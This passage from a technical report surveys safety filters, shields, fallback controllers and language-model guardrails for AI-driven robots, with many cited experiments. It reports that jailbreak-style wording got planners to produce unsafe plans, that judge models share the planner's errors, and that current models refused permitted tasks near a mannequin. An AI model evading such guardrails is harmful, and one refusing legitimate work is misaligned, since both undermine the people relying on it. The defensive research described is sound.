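The equation sets the value to the smaller of the current margin and the best value that any command can reach in the next step. A computer lays a grid over all the states, starts with *V* = *ℓ* and applies the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. The states where *V* is zero or more form the largest possible safe set. At 1.6 m and 2 m/s, the robot's margin is 1.4 m now but shrinks to 0.4 m even with the best braking, so *V* = 0.4 m. This equals the earlier *h*, although the calculation did not use the braking-distance formula.

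The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid values per variable, the grid for the warehouse robot has 10,000 points. The grid for an arm with seven joint angles and seven joint speeds would have 10²⁸, far more than any computer can store. Neural networks can approximate *V* for such machines, but the approximation has no formal guarantee.

Filters based on reachability often switch to the safest command when *V* comes close to zero, which can cause chattering. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, simulated an upright pendulum while a deliberately bad controller applied full torque, first one way and then the other, for six seconds. A simple switching filter kept the pendulum within its angle and speed limits, but the torque jumped back and forth at the edge of the safe set, which would wear out motors and gears on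 a real machine. The filter's safe set also covered only a small part of the permitted states. Barrier functions reduce chattering because they intervene gradually, and they can use *V* in place of a hand-written *h*.

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, compared switching with gradual correction on a robot arm that had to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. Nobody can write a formula for spilling, so people labelled camera images as spilled or not spilled. The researchers trained a network to estimate *V* for any action the arm might take, using these labels and a learned model of each action's effects.

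A network trained only to separate safe states from unsafe ones gives nearly the same score to every safe state, and the score drops suddenly at the boundary. The filter then cannot use the score to compare the safety of different actions until it is almost too late to avoid an unsafe state. Nakamura and colleagues therefore penalized steep changes in the score during training. They also trained the network on actions that the AI controller would choose, because a network trained only on cautious actions scores other actions inaccurately.

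They ran 60 trials per method, 20 from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled without lifting the bag | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Gradual, without the penalty on steep changes | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Gradual, with the penalty | 0% | 20% | 80% |

With switching, the arm stalled in every trial where it would otherwise have spilled. The gradual filter helped only when the score was smooth enough to guide the arm toward a safer way of lifting. Seeing no spills in 60 trials is encouraging, but the true spill rate could still be nearly 5%.

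### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter checks one command at a time instead of calculating the whole safe set. On each cycle, it simulates the requested command for one cycle, followed by a backup plan that brings the machine to a safe state. If the simulated machine stays within its limits throughout, the filter lets the command through and stores the plan. If not, the machine follows the plan stored on the previous cycle. As long as the machine starts with a valid plan and the model is right, the machine always has a verified way to reach a safe state.

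For the warehouse robot, the backup plan is full braking. Suppose the predictive filter runs 20 times a second. At top speed, the robot needs 1.7 m to stop, including its margin, and travels another 0.1 m in one cycle, so the filter lets it cruise until it is 1.8 m from the wall. The barrier filter with *α* = 1 per second starts to slow it at 3.7 m. The robot therefore works faster with the predictive filter but stops more abruptly.

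A very simple backup plan can protect a complicated machine. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 training flight in May 2016 on which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dropped from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 feet in under ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

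Other predictive filters search for a new plan on every cycle. This permits more commands than a fixed plan, but the computer has to finish the search before the cycle ends. A filter can also keep a machine within its limits and still let it behave badly, as when a car weaves from side to side without leaving its lane. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) adds conditions that also make the vehicle settle on its intended path, and demonstrates them in a driver-assistance scenario. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three filters built around a backup controller by the states in which each leaves the main controller alone. This comparison is useful to buyers because filters with equally strong proofs can differ a lot in how often they interrupt the work.

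*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) provides the best hardware evidence for this approach. Its filter slows or stops a robot arm but never moves it off the path chosen by the AI controller. A thousand times a second, the filter calculates everywhere the arm and a nearby person could reach before the arm has stopped. The calculation allows for sensor delay, measurement errors and the person's maximum speed and acceleration.

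The arm took blocks from a moving hand, put a fork into the mouth of a printed face, and sorted blocks while a person reached for others. Most runs used diffusion policies, which generate movements learned from human demonstrations, and one set used SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model. Over four sets of 30 runs, the unfiltered controllers completed 79% of the tasks but broke a safety limit in every run. With the filter, they completed 80% and broke no limits. At 95% confidence, 120 runs without a violation show only that the violation rate is below about 2.5% per run, so the case for the filter's safety still depends mainly on its proof and on the assumed limits for the person's movements.

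Römer and colleagues also tried a barrier function filter in the sorting task. The robot succeeded 43% of the time with it, compared with 80% with their own filter. The barrier filter pushed the arm away from the person and into positions that were missing from the demonstrations, where the controller often failed to recover. Their own filter was also faster, taking 0.20 ms to compute each step instead of 0.64 ms. Braking along the path works well around people, who usually move on, but if someone leaves a box on the path, the arm waits in front of it indefinitely.

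### Shielding

Some rules concern discrete steps and are hard to express as a distance. For example, a robot may not enter a one-lane aisle while another robot is in it. A shield enforces such a rule with an automaton, which is a finite list of states and the states that each action can lead to.

Engineers compute the shield before the machine starts work. A program marks every state that breaks the rule. It then marks every state in which every available action could, depending on the surroundings, lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until there are no new states to mark. During operation, the shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state.

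An automaton can also model the warehouse robot's approach to a wall. The free distance beyond the margin is divided into cells of 0.5 m. The robot's speed is 0, 1 or 2 m/s and can change by at most one level every half second. To be safe, the program calculates the distance covered in each step using the higher of the starting and ending speeds. Stopping from 2 m/s therefore takes two cells in the first step and one in the second, a total of 1.5 m. With three or four free cells at top speed, the shield allows the robot only to slow down. With five or more, it also allows the robot to hold its speed.

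The real braking distance is 1 m, so the robot loses half a metre because the cells are coarse. Smaller cells would reduce this loss but increase the number of states. Adding machines increases that number much faster. If each of ten robots has 300 possible states, the automaton for all of them has about 6 × 10²⁴, so engineers have to split the problem into small areas such as single aisles.

Shields can also cause deadlock. If two robots meet at opposite ends of a one-lane aisle, waiting is always safe for both, so a shield that enforces only safety lets them wait forever. A priority rule solves this case. In general, designers have to require progress separately, because improving the safety rules won't produce it.

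### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Guarantee if the model is right | Model needed | Computing load | Conservatism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | Stays in the chosen safe set while a permitted command exists | Equations of motion and a valid *h* | Small optimization every cycle | Depends on *α* and on how well *h* fits the machine |
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Stays in the largest possible safe set | Equations of motion with few variables | Very heavy beforehand, light in operation | Lowest, if the grid is fine enough |
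| Predictive safety filter | Always has a verified plan that ends in a safe state | Equations of motion and a backup plan | Simulation or search every cycle | Depends on how good the backup plan is |
| Shielding | Never breaks the logical rule | Finite list of states, actions and outcomes | Heavy beforehand, light in operation | High if the cells are coarse |

For the warehouse robot, a predictive filter with full braking as its plan is probably the best choice, because the plan is easy to verify and slows the robot only a little. A barrier function would suit tall loads, which need gentle braking, and a shield could handle right of way in narrow aisles. All three have to use the braking and delay figures from the original hazard analysis.

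### Filters on vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model has no built-in list of obstacles, so a filter for it needs its own way of finding them. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds such a filter to Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model without retraining it. A second AI model names the object most likely to be in the way, and cameras locate it. The software encloses the object and the robot's hand in ellipsoids, and a barrier function keeps the ellipsoids apart.

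Hu and colleagues ran 1,600 simulated episodes on cluttered tables. The filter raised the share of collision-free episodes from 17.1% to 68.9% and took only 0.356 ms per step. The task completion rate also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, because the arm less often knocked over objects that then got in its way. On the longest tasks, however, the completion rate fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

This is a small improvement by the standards of industrial safety. Collisions fell from 82.9% to 31.1% of episodes, a factor of 2.7, while even SIL 1 requires a factor of ten. The proof that the hand will never hit the obstacle holds only if the software has found the right object and enclosed all of it. Hu and colleagues blame the remaining collisions on obstacles that the software misidentified or located badly, and on parts of the arm that the filter did not guard.

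Later experiments by Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, can be used to check this explanation. When Agarwal reran Hu's filter, collisions occurred in 30.8% of episodes, close to the original figure. In a direct comparison using stationary objects, guarding the wrist and forearm as well as the hand reduced the collision rate from 31.3% to 25.2%.

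Agarwal then made the objects move. In one test, an object slid 30 cm across the table, and the researchers varied how much information the filter had about it.

| What the filter knew about the moving object | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|
| No filter | 46.0% |
| Its position at the start | 30.3% |
| Its position as tracked by camera | 22.4% |
| Its exact shape and movement | 18.4% |

Better perception would therefore prevent only a small share of the remaining collisions. Agarwal's filter does not guard the upper arm, and its model of how the arm's joints respond is approximate. The filter also treats the object as stationary between updates. When the optimization has no solution, the software carries out the AI controller's original command. This is a poor default because the filter stops protecting the machine when the rules are hardest to satisfy. A stop would usually be safer.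 The collision figures include very light touches, because Agarwal counted any episode in which the object moved more than 1 mm.

A safety filter cannot protect against obstacles that the sensors miss, however good its proof. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) expresses risk as the rate of hazardous behaviour multiplied by three probabilities: that the behaviour leads to a critical event, that nothing can control the event, and that severe harm follows. A filter reduces the second probability, but not below the probability that the sensors miss the obstacle. Suppose the warehouse robot's controller heads for an obstacle once every 100 hours, and the camera misses one obstacle in 100. Even a perfect filter then lets through one dangerous approach every 10,000 hours, or 10⁻⁴ per hour. The limit for the robot's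 protective function is 10⁻⁷ per hour, so a filter that depends on the camera cannot replace the laser scanner wired to the brakes.

Filters also leave more work unfinished. In Agarwal's tests with stationary objects, the filter raised the share of episodes that ended with neither a collision nor a completed task from 1.5% to 21.9%. On a small physical arm, the filter reduced the runs in which the arm touched the hazard from 11 of 16 to 3, but completed tasks also fell from 13 to 11. One cause is that the model plans ten actions at a time and gets no feedback on the filter's corrections until it plans the next ten.

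*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tried to solve this problem through training. The tests used a full-size robot arm for two tasks, putting a sponge into a basket and closing a drawer, with an obstacle across the direct path and 20 trials per setting. Without a filter, the model π0.5 hit the obstacle in every trial and completed 30% and 45% of the trials in the two tasks. With a barrier filter it never hit the obstacle, but it completed only 5% of the trials in each task. The filter pushed the arm around the obstacle, into positions from which the model had never learned to continue.

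The researchers then varied the 150 demonstrations they had added to a basic set of 50. People now reached the goal along curved paths or from the left or right, with no obstacle in the way, instead of repeating the direct movement. With the filter on, π0.5 now completed 65% of the sponge trials and 75% of the drawer trials. Demonstrations of people going around obstacles raised these rates to 75% and 90%. The total number of demonstrations stayed the same, so the gains came from variety rather than quantity.

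This remedy requires new demonstrations and retraining, so engineers cannot just add the filter to a finished controller. The filter is still needed after retraining. When Huang and colleagues switched it off in the sponge task, the model trained on varied paths avoided collisions in 80% of trials with familiar obstacles and 50% with unfamiliar ones. The model trained to go around obstacles did worse, at 65% and 35%.

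## Limits for robots that follow instructions in language

A safety filter can keep a robot arm from touching anyone and still let it set a hot pan down within a toddler's reach. The arm stays within its speed, force and distance limits, but the action is dangerous because the pan is hot and a small child is nearby. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, call protection against such harm semantic safety. It covers common-sense constraints, such as keeping soft toys off hot stoves or not serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy, which are too numerous to list in full. The warehouse robot could likewise stay within its limits and block a fire exit if someone tells it to leave a bin "by the door".

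### From an instruction to a motion

Often, one model, the planner, reads the instruction and the camera images and breaks the task into steps, and a second, the action model, turns each step into motor commands. In Google DeepMind's latest system, the planner is a reasoning model called Gemini Robotics ER 2 and the action model is a vision-language-action model (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Developers register the action model as a tool that the planner can call (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*).

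For "put the pan on the table", the planner might produce four steps: go to the stove, grasp the pan, go to the table, release. Engineers can place a check at several points:

- on the instruction, before planning starts
- on the whole plan
- on each step, before it runs
- on an operation that cannot be undone, such as opening the gripper, just before it happens
- on the motor commands, many times a second

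An early check covers the purpose of the task but cannot account for a child who walks in later. A filter on motor commands uses current positions and speeds, but these are the same for a hot pan and a cold one. A list of permitted functions that includes `release` allows the robot to let go of the pan anywhere.

### Written rules as constraints on the plan

RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, developed, checks the whole plan. A designer writes a few general rules, such as "do not harm anyone". While the robot works, a language model combines these rules with a map of the places and objects the robot has found, and writes constraints for that site in temporal logic, a notation for what must always hold or in what order things must happen. For the warehouse robot, two constraints might be:

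always not place(bin, exit_3)

not lift(bin) until inspect(bin)

Ordinary software then turns the constraints into an automaton, like the one a shield uses, and checks each step of the plan against it. If the plan breaks a constraint, the software replaces the plan with one that satisfies every constraint.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard on seven kinds of harmful task, including blocking an emergency exit and entering a hazardous area. They used ten wordings of each task at three simulated sites, for 210 trials per condition. When requests were worded to defeat the robot's planner's own refusals, the planner produced unsafe plans in 92.3% of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. On a real wheeled robot, all 35 such requests led to unsafe plans without RoboGuard, and none did with it.

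RoboGuard refused none of the ten safe tasks, but a sample that small is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to 26% on such tasks. The safe tasks were also easy to tell apart from the harmful ones, since they involved finding objects and inspecting harmless areas.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies the constraints, but the language model can still write the wrong ones. When the researchers removed the model's step-by-step reasoning, unsafe plans in the office-building tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. The remaining failures involved complicated timing or objects with more than one use, such as a hammer, which can also be a weapon.

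The map can be wrong too. In one test the map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore and added a constraint only after the mapping software had found someone. If the software had missed that person, RoboGuard would have had no constraint to enforce. Zheng and colleagues therefore want perception software to report "unknown" when its evidence is weak, so that later checks do not treat a gap in the map as empty space.

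### Models that judge scenes and actions

Engineers can also leave the rules in ordinary language and ask a model whether an action breaks them. Sermanet and colleagues, who call such a set of rules a constitution, generated constitutions automatically from images and hospital injury reports. They tested them on ASIMOV, a benchmark that asks whether an instruction is undesirable in a given scene. The highest rate of agreement with human labels was 84.3%. Some of the disagreement is probably unavoidable, because people also differ about what is desirable.

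A second version, ASIMOV-2.0, tests recognizing a danger and acting on it separately. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues gave models 319 written scenarios based on injury reports (*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, 2025). GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely type of injury 92.3% of the time on average, but the best score for judging how a proposed action would change the risk was only 74%. Another test showed models 164 images, each paired with a limit on the robot, such as its maximum payload, and asked them to point to objects the robot could handle. Depending on the model, 38.6% to 75% of the answers broke the limit.

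Those scores date from September 2025, and newer models do better. Hansen and Xu report significant gains for Gemini Robotics ER 2 in following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. In their tests, the model stopped a humanoid robot when someone came close and resumed work once the area was clear.

ER 2 is still weak at timing. When it had to find the moment of a key event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, its average error was 0.96 s. At top speed, the warehouse robot travels 1.9 m in that time, which is more than its stopping distance. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* states that stopping for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", so the robot still needs its laser scanner to stop for people.

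The newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out with ER 2 in July 2026 and tests how well the planner supervises the action model. It measures whether the planner refuses unsafe calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when uncertain. Parada's announcement gives no scores for it, and the model card from Google DeepMind (2026) refers readers to a separate safety report. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), the benchmark covers payload, reach and uncertainty but does not test faults that occur partway through a task. Related benchmarks do not measure how long a real robot takes to respond safely after the first sign of danger.

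### Gates around current models

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on current models. Its system puts three gates around a planner. The first checks the instruction, the second checks each action, and the third checks gripper openings and pouring just before they happen. At each gate, a fast model called Jev uses the camera images to score safety from 0 to 1. An approval covers only the current task, action or operation, so permission to carry a knife to a basket does not include permission to drop it after a hand has entered the basket.

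The tests cover 92 simulated tasks, each run three times, and 13 tasks on a real arm with harmless props. In one task, a person asks the robot to hand them a pan that someone has heated. In others, the robot has to refuse to put a plastic bag in a crib or a lighter in a child's lunchbox. Zhu and colleagues also counted actions likely to cause harm, such as carrying a knife over a hand.

| Planner | Harm in simulation, without LEASH | With LEASH | Harmful runs out of 13 on the real arm, without LEASH | With LEASH |
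|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | not tested | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | not tested | not tested | 10 | 5 |

Thirteen runs without harm show only that the true rate of harm is probably below about 21%. The table also cannot show how much the gates contributed, because LEASH also gives the planner 13 written safety rules that the other planners did not receive. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes a similar problem with task success rates, which mix the effects of the planner, the action model, the tools and the number of retries.

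Much of the improvement in safety probably came from the rules. In simulation, Jev blocked only about half of the harmful instructions. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, now following the rules, refused all the remaining instructions that were harmful from the start. The weaker planners followed the rules less often, and Jev failed to block some of their unsafe actions.

Across all tasks, LEASH slightly increased the share that GPT-6 Astra completed safely, from 79.0% to 80.8%. In tasks that required a safer route or method, such as carrying a drink around a laptop instead of over it, Astra's harm rate fell from 32% to zero, but the share of runs that ended safely but unfinished rose from 11% to 40%. With GPT-6 Luna as the judge instead of Jev, only 13% were unfinished, so many of the failures seem to come from Jev's mistakes. However, Luna took about 12 s per review and Jev about 2 s. The researchers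 could label only the actions that ran, so nobody knows how many of the blocked actions were safe.

On the real robot arm, the models often refused to work near people. One task was to move a cleaver around a mannequin's hand, and another was to put a small knife down close to it. Astra had completed 30 of 36 similar runs in simulation without LEASH. On the real arm, Astra, Sol, Opus and Gemini completed neither task, with or without LEASH. When the researchers replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip, the same models started at once. Zhu and colleagues suspect that built-in rules make the models overcautious near people. Such refusals prevent injuries, but they also encourage users to switch the protection off.

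### Commands that make the task impossible

A command can also be safe at every moment and still make the task fail. Suppose the warehouse robot has enough charge to travel 300 m, and collecting a bin and returning to the charger takes 250 m. If the planner adds an 80 m detour, the robot will stop 30 m short of the charger, even though it never came near anyone.

Tsai and Hariri used a driving simulator to test a monitor for such commands (*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, 2026). Each mission had required checkpoints, restricted zones and a fuel budget. Before a command runs, the monitor simulates the next few steps and rejects the command if the car would become unsafe or could no longer finish the mission. The researchers then made the planner skip checkpoints, enter restricted zones or waste fuel.

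Without a monitor, the car completed 44% of 108 missions. Three systems that checked only driving safety detected none of the faulty commands, and the car completed 40% to 48% of missions with them. The mission monitor raised the figure to 73%. With a learned controller, it raised the success rate from 28% to 75% over 36 missions. None of these planners used language, but the monitor checks only the command, so it should also work with a language model that issues commands in the same form.

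The monitor has to simulate enough steps ahead. With one or two steps, it intervened too late and the success rate was only 52% to 54%, compared with 72% with four. In missions without faults, it wrongly rejected 8% of good commands with four steps, 11% with six and 2% with eight. Simulating more steps should not reduce false rejections so sharply, so these figures probably reflect chance in a small number of runs.

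In all 30 missions that failed despite the monitor, the fallback had started, but it only slowed the car and kept it in its lane. A car that has missed a checkpoint needs a new route.

### Which rules can become formulas

A rule can be written as a formula if it concerns things the robot can measure or count. Many household rules do not, but a stricter, measurable rule can sometimes replace them.

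| Rule | Measurable version | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep fire exits clear | Put nothing down within 2 m of a mapped exit | Exits missing from the map |
| Give at most one sleeping pill a night | Count the pills and stop at one | Pills that someone else gave |
| Do not carry drinks over electronics | Keep open cups 20 cm to the side of any detected device | Devices the camera misses |
| Keep hot pans away from children | Treat every pan as hot for an hour after it leaves the stove, and put it down only at the back of the worktop | Also stops the robot from serving adults at the table |
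| Do not hand over a weapon | None, because a hammer is also a tool | Depends on what the person intends |

The hot-pan rule's fixed time and place remove the need to judge temperature or guess how far a child can reach, but the rule also forbids many harmless actions, as such rules usually do. The only comparable rule for the hammer would be to forbid hammers altogether, so if they are allowed, a model or a person has to judge the situation.

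### When the judge shares the planner's errors

The main objection to using a model as a judge is that it may make the same mistakes as the planner. Suppose one plan in 100 is unsafe and the judge misses one unsafe plan in 20. If their errors are independent, the judge approves an unsafe plan about once in every 2,000 plans. If half of the unsafe plans result from something that neither model can recognize, such as a hot pan that looks cold, the rate rises to about one in 190.

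Jindal and colleagues found an example of such a shared error. They told three models that a robot's gripper was a simple clamp that could not stop an object from rotating out of its grip, and asked where to grasp the object. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, each trained by a different company, all chose unsafe points. Choosing a judge from another company is therefore not enough to make its errors independent.

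RoboGuard's results are consistent with this, even though the planner and the guard both used GPT-4o and the guard still prevented nearly all the unsafe plans. The guard never received the user's request, so wording that caused the planner to produce an unsafe plan could not affect the guard. Separate inputs protect against errors that come from the input, but not against errors that come from knowledge both models lack, as in the hammer failure.

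Developers reply that the judge is only one layer. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a system that layers semantic reasoning above low-level protection such as collision avoidance. On the warehouse robot, the speed cap and the laser scanner work the same way whatever the plan contains, so even if the planner and the judge both fail to detect a person, the robot cannot drive into that person at full speed.

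This reply is convincing for collisions but not for the hot pan. Speed and force limits do not stop a robot from gently releasing a pan in the wrong place, so the judge may be the only protection left. Engineers then have to restrict the task, for example by applying the stricter rule about where pans may go or by requiring a person to confirm each release. If neither is practical in a home with small children, the robot should not be allowed to pick up hot pans.

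## Detecting trouble and switching to a backup controller

A safety filter or a judging model corrects one command or one plan and then lets the AI controller continue. That is not enough if the controller's computer has crashed, a sensor has failed, or the controller heads for the same rack after every correction. In these cases, a backup controller has to take over early enough to bring the machine to its safe state.

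### The Simplex architecture

Most designs for this follow the Simplex architecture. Its inventors proposed it in 1994 as a safe way to test new controllers on hazardous machines, according to Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*. It has three parts:

- The AI controller does the work. It performs well, but nobody has verified it.
- The backup controller is simple enough to verify. On the warehouse robot, it applies the brakes fully.
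- The decision module reads the state of the machine and the AI controller's next command, and chooses which controller's command reaches the actuators.

Engineers have to verify only the backup controller and the decision module. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to repeat this work when the AI controller changes, which helps if its developers retrain it every month. Hobbs and colleagues still want some prior confidence in the AI controller, because a bad one would trigger the backup many times a day.

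### The switching rule

A backup controller can rescue the machine only from some states, which make up its recoverable region *R*. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define *R* as the largest set of states that contains no unsafe state and that the machine never leaves while the backup is in control. The decision module then applies one rule:

switch to the backup if *f*(*x*, *u*) is not in *R*.

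Here *x* is the present state, *u* is the AI controller's next command, and *f*(*x*, *u*) is the state one control cycle later. If disturbances make several next states possible, the module switches to the backup when any of them lies outside *R*. A backup that can only brake has a smaller *R* than one that can also steer around an obstacle.

For the warehouse robot, *R* contains every state in which the free distance is at least the stopping distance plus the 0.2 m margin, which comes to 1.7 m at top speed. If the decision module waited until the robot reached the limit of 0.2 m from a rack, the robot would hit the rack at its full speed of 2 m/s, because it travels 0.5 m before its brakes take hold.

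Waiting until the robot has left *R* is also too late, though by less. If the module checks 20 times a second, it may measure the robot at 1.71 m from a rack, which is acceptable, and at 1.61 m on the next check. The robot needs 1.5 m to stop, so it ends up 0.11 m from the rack and has used almost half of its margin. Under the rule above, the module switches at 1.71 m because it predicts that the robot will be at 1.61 m by the next check.

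The decision to switch depends on the AI controller's command as well as the robot's state. At 1.5 m/s and 1.25 m from a rack, the robot may hold its speed for another cycle. If the AI controller instead commands an acceleration of 1 m/s², the robot would be 1.17 m from the rack after that cycle and need 1.19 m to stop safely, so the module switches to the backup controller.

Some designers leave out the prediction. Nesti and colleagues balanced a pendulum upright with a neural network and a simpler backup, and their decision module checked only the current state. They acknowledge that a guarantee requires looking one step ahead, but their computer had little time to spare. Because their estimate of *R* was much smaller than the true region, the module still switched early enough in every experiment. This compromise is reasonable for a laboratory pendulum, but for a machine that can injure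 people, engineers would need to show that the gap between the estimate and the true region is always larger than the distance the state can move in one step.

### How far ahead to look

The rule checks one cycle ahead, which is enough only if *f* describes the machine accurately. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, measured the effect of an inaccurate *f*. Their wheeled robot had to stay within 1 m of a path, and its decision module ran every 0.05 s. They calculated *R* from simple equations of motion that ignored wheel slip, actuator delay and limits on acceleration.

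They first simulated 4,000 runs with those same equations and reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds in each. Looking one cycle ahead was always enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m. They then injected faults on the real robot while it drove in circles at about 1 m/s. The table totals their results across three circle sizes and three choices of backup.

| Look-ahead | Switches to the backup | Times the robot left the 1 m limit | Largest distance from the path |
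|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s (1 cycle) | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s (5 cycles) | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s (10 cycles) | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s (15 cycles) | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

A rule with a proof therefore failed in more than half of the cases on real hardware. The longer look-ahead fixed this, but Jäger and colleagues found the right value by trial and error, so it has no proof. Although seventy switches produced no violations, the true violation rate could still be about 4%.

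A longer look-ahead also makes the machine switch to its backup controller earlier. With a look-ahead of 0.75 s, the warehouse robot travelling at top speed would switch 3.2 m from a rack instead of 1.8 m. A shorter look-ahead would probably be enough, because the robot's region already includes the braking delay that was missing from Jäger's equations.

Jäger and colleagues also gave the robot two backups, a slow one that could recover from larger errors and a fast one that recovered sooner. In simulation, the main controller could drift 0.44 m on average before a switch with both backups, compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m with only one. On the real robot, all three violations at 0.5 s occurred with the pair, so the extra drift allowed was a small gain for the added risk.

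In a final test, a neural network trained on a person's driving steered the robot around an urban track with a look-ahead of 0.6 s. Over three runs, the network needed about one brief intervention per run, and the robot stayed within 0.41 m of the path.

### What can trigger a fallback

The switching rule covers only dangers that appear in the predicted state. Engineers add other triggers for faults in the computers, the sensors and the surroundings.

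| Trigger | Example on the warehouse robot | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted departure from the safe envelope | The next command would leave too little room to stop | Dangerous commands, whatever their cause | Obstacles the sensors miss, brakes weaker than assumed |
| Missed deadline or lost heartbeat | No new command for 0.15 s | Crashed or overloaded computers, broken cables | Wrong commands that arrive on time |
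| Implausible sensor value | The distance to a wall stays constant while the robot drives toward it | Frozen, disconnected or wildly wrong sensors | Slow drift and believable errors |
| Unfamiliar input | A camera image unlike any in the training data | Conditions the AI controller never learned | Familiar scenes that it misjudges |
| Disagreement between channels | Camera and scanner place the nearest object 1 m apart | A fault in one channel | A fault that affects both channels alike |
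| Exit from the operational design domain | The lights fail, or someone opens the gate of a closed aisle | Conditions outside those the designers approved | Conditions that no sensor measures, such as a wet floor |

A heartbeat is a short message that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. One part of a program may keep sending heartbeats after the part that calculates commands has frozen, so checking the commands themselves is safer. On Nesti's pendulum, the decision module checked every 2 ms whether the neural network had delivered a new output. The network had 4 ms to produce each output, and the slowest of 10,000 took 3.98 ms. Those outputs represent only 40 seconds of operation, so a late one is likely eventually, and the backup has to handle it.

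Plausibility checks on distance sensors should accept a sudden short reading but treat a sudden long one as suspect. If the scanner's reading drops from 5 m to 1 m between two checks, a person may have stepped out from behind a rack. A check that assumes the object was in view all along would calculate a speed of 80 m/s and could wrongly reject the reading.

When two channels disagree, the disagreement alone does not show which one is wrong. A third channel allows a majority vote. If the channels measure distance, the robot can instead use the shorter reading, though it will sometimes brake needlessly.

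Detectors for unfamiliar inputs are the least mature of these triggers. Nesti and colleagues did not test them but name them as future work. At ten images a second, a detector that wrongly flags one image in 1,000 would raise a false alarm every 100 seconds on average, so for now such detectors are better suited to slowing the robot than to stopping it.

A machine often leaves its operational design domain gradually, as when daylight fades, and can then start a gentle fallback before it reaches the boundary. It can also leave without warning, as when a car drives into a fog bank.

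Nesti and colleagues also tested a four-wheeled rover that drove itself along a 20 m laboratory corridor. As the rover approached an obstacle, its decision module used laser scanner distances to cap its speed at 1.5 m/s, then at 1 m/s, and finally to order a stop. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the module ordered the stop within one 100 ms scanner cycle. When they doubled the neural network's speed commands to imitate a cyberattack, the rover weaved more, but the caps slowed it near the walls and it finished the course. These demonstrations show that the mechanism works, but they are too few to estimate a failure rate.

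### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a monitor on the warehouse robot runs ten checks a second and gives one false alarm per million checks. It runs 864,000 checks a day, so it causes about 0.86 needless fallbacks per robot per day. A fleet of 1,000 robots would have 864 a day. If a worker needs five minutes to inspect and restart each robot, that is 72 hours of work a day, or nine eight-hour shifts. Six monitors on each robot, all with the same error rate, would cause about 5,200 needless fallbacks a day across the fleet.

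False alarms also change how people react. If a robot is in real trouble once every 100 days, workers will see about 86 false alarms for every real one, and will probably begin to restart robots without checking them.

One way to reduce needless fallbacks is to require two alarms in a row. The benefit is limited because false alarms are rarely independent. A reflection that confuses the scanner usually lasts longer than the 0.1 s between checks. If one false alarm in ten persists until the next check, each robot would still have one needless fallback every 12 days, compared with one in about 3,000 years if false alarms were independent. The second check also delays a real fallback by 0.1 s, so the robot has to react when a walking person is 4.06 m away instead of 3.7 m.

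If engineers can find what causes a false alarm, fixing that works better than adjusting the alarm threshold. Jäger's robot had a false alarm when its navigation software replaced the planned path with a new one, which made the path appear to bend suddenly. No threshold would have separated that bend from a real one, but the decision module could have checked whether the path had just changed.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues compare aircraft with lifts. A lift door that reopens for no reason delays passengers by a few seconds, so its designers can accept many false alarms to avoid closing the door on someone. An aircraft that takes control from its pilot for no reason may ruin the mission or cause an accident.

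### When the AI controller may take over again

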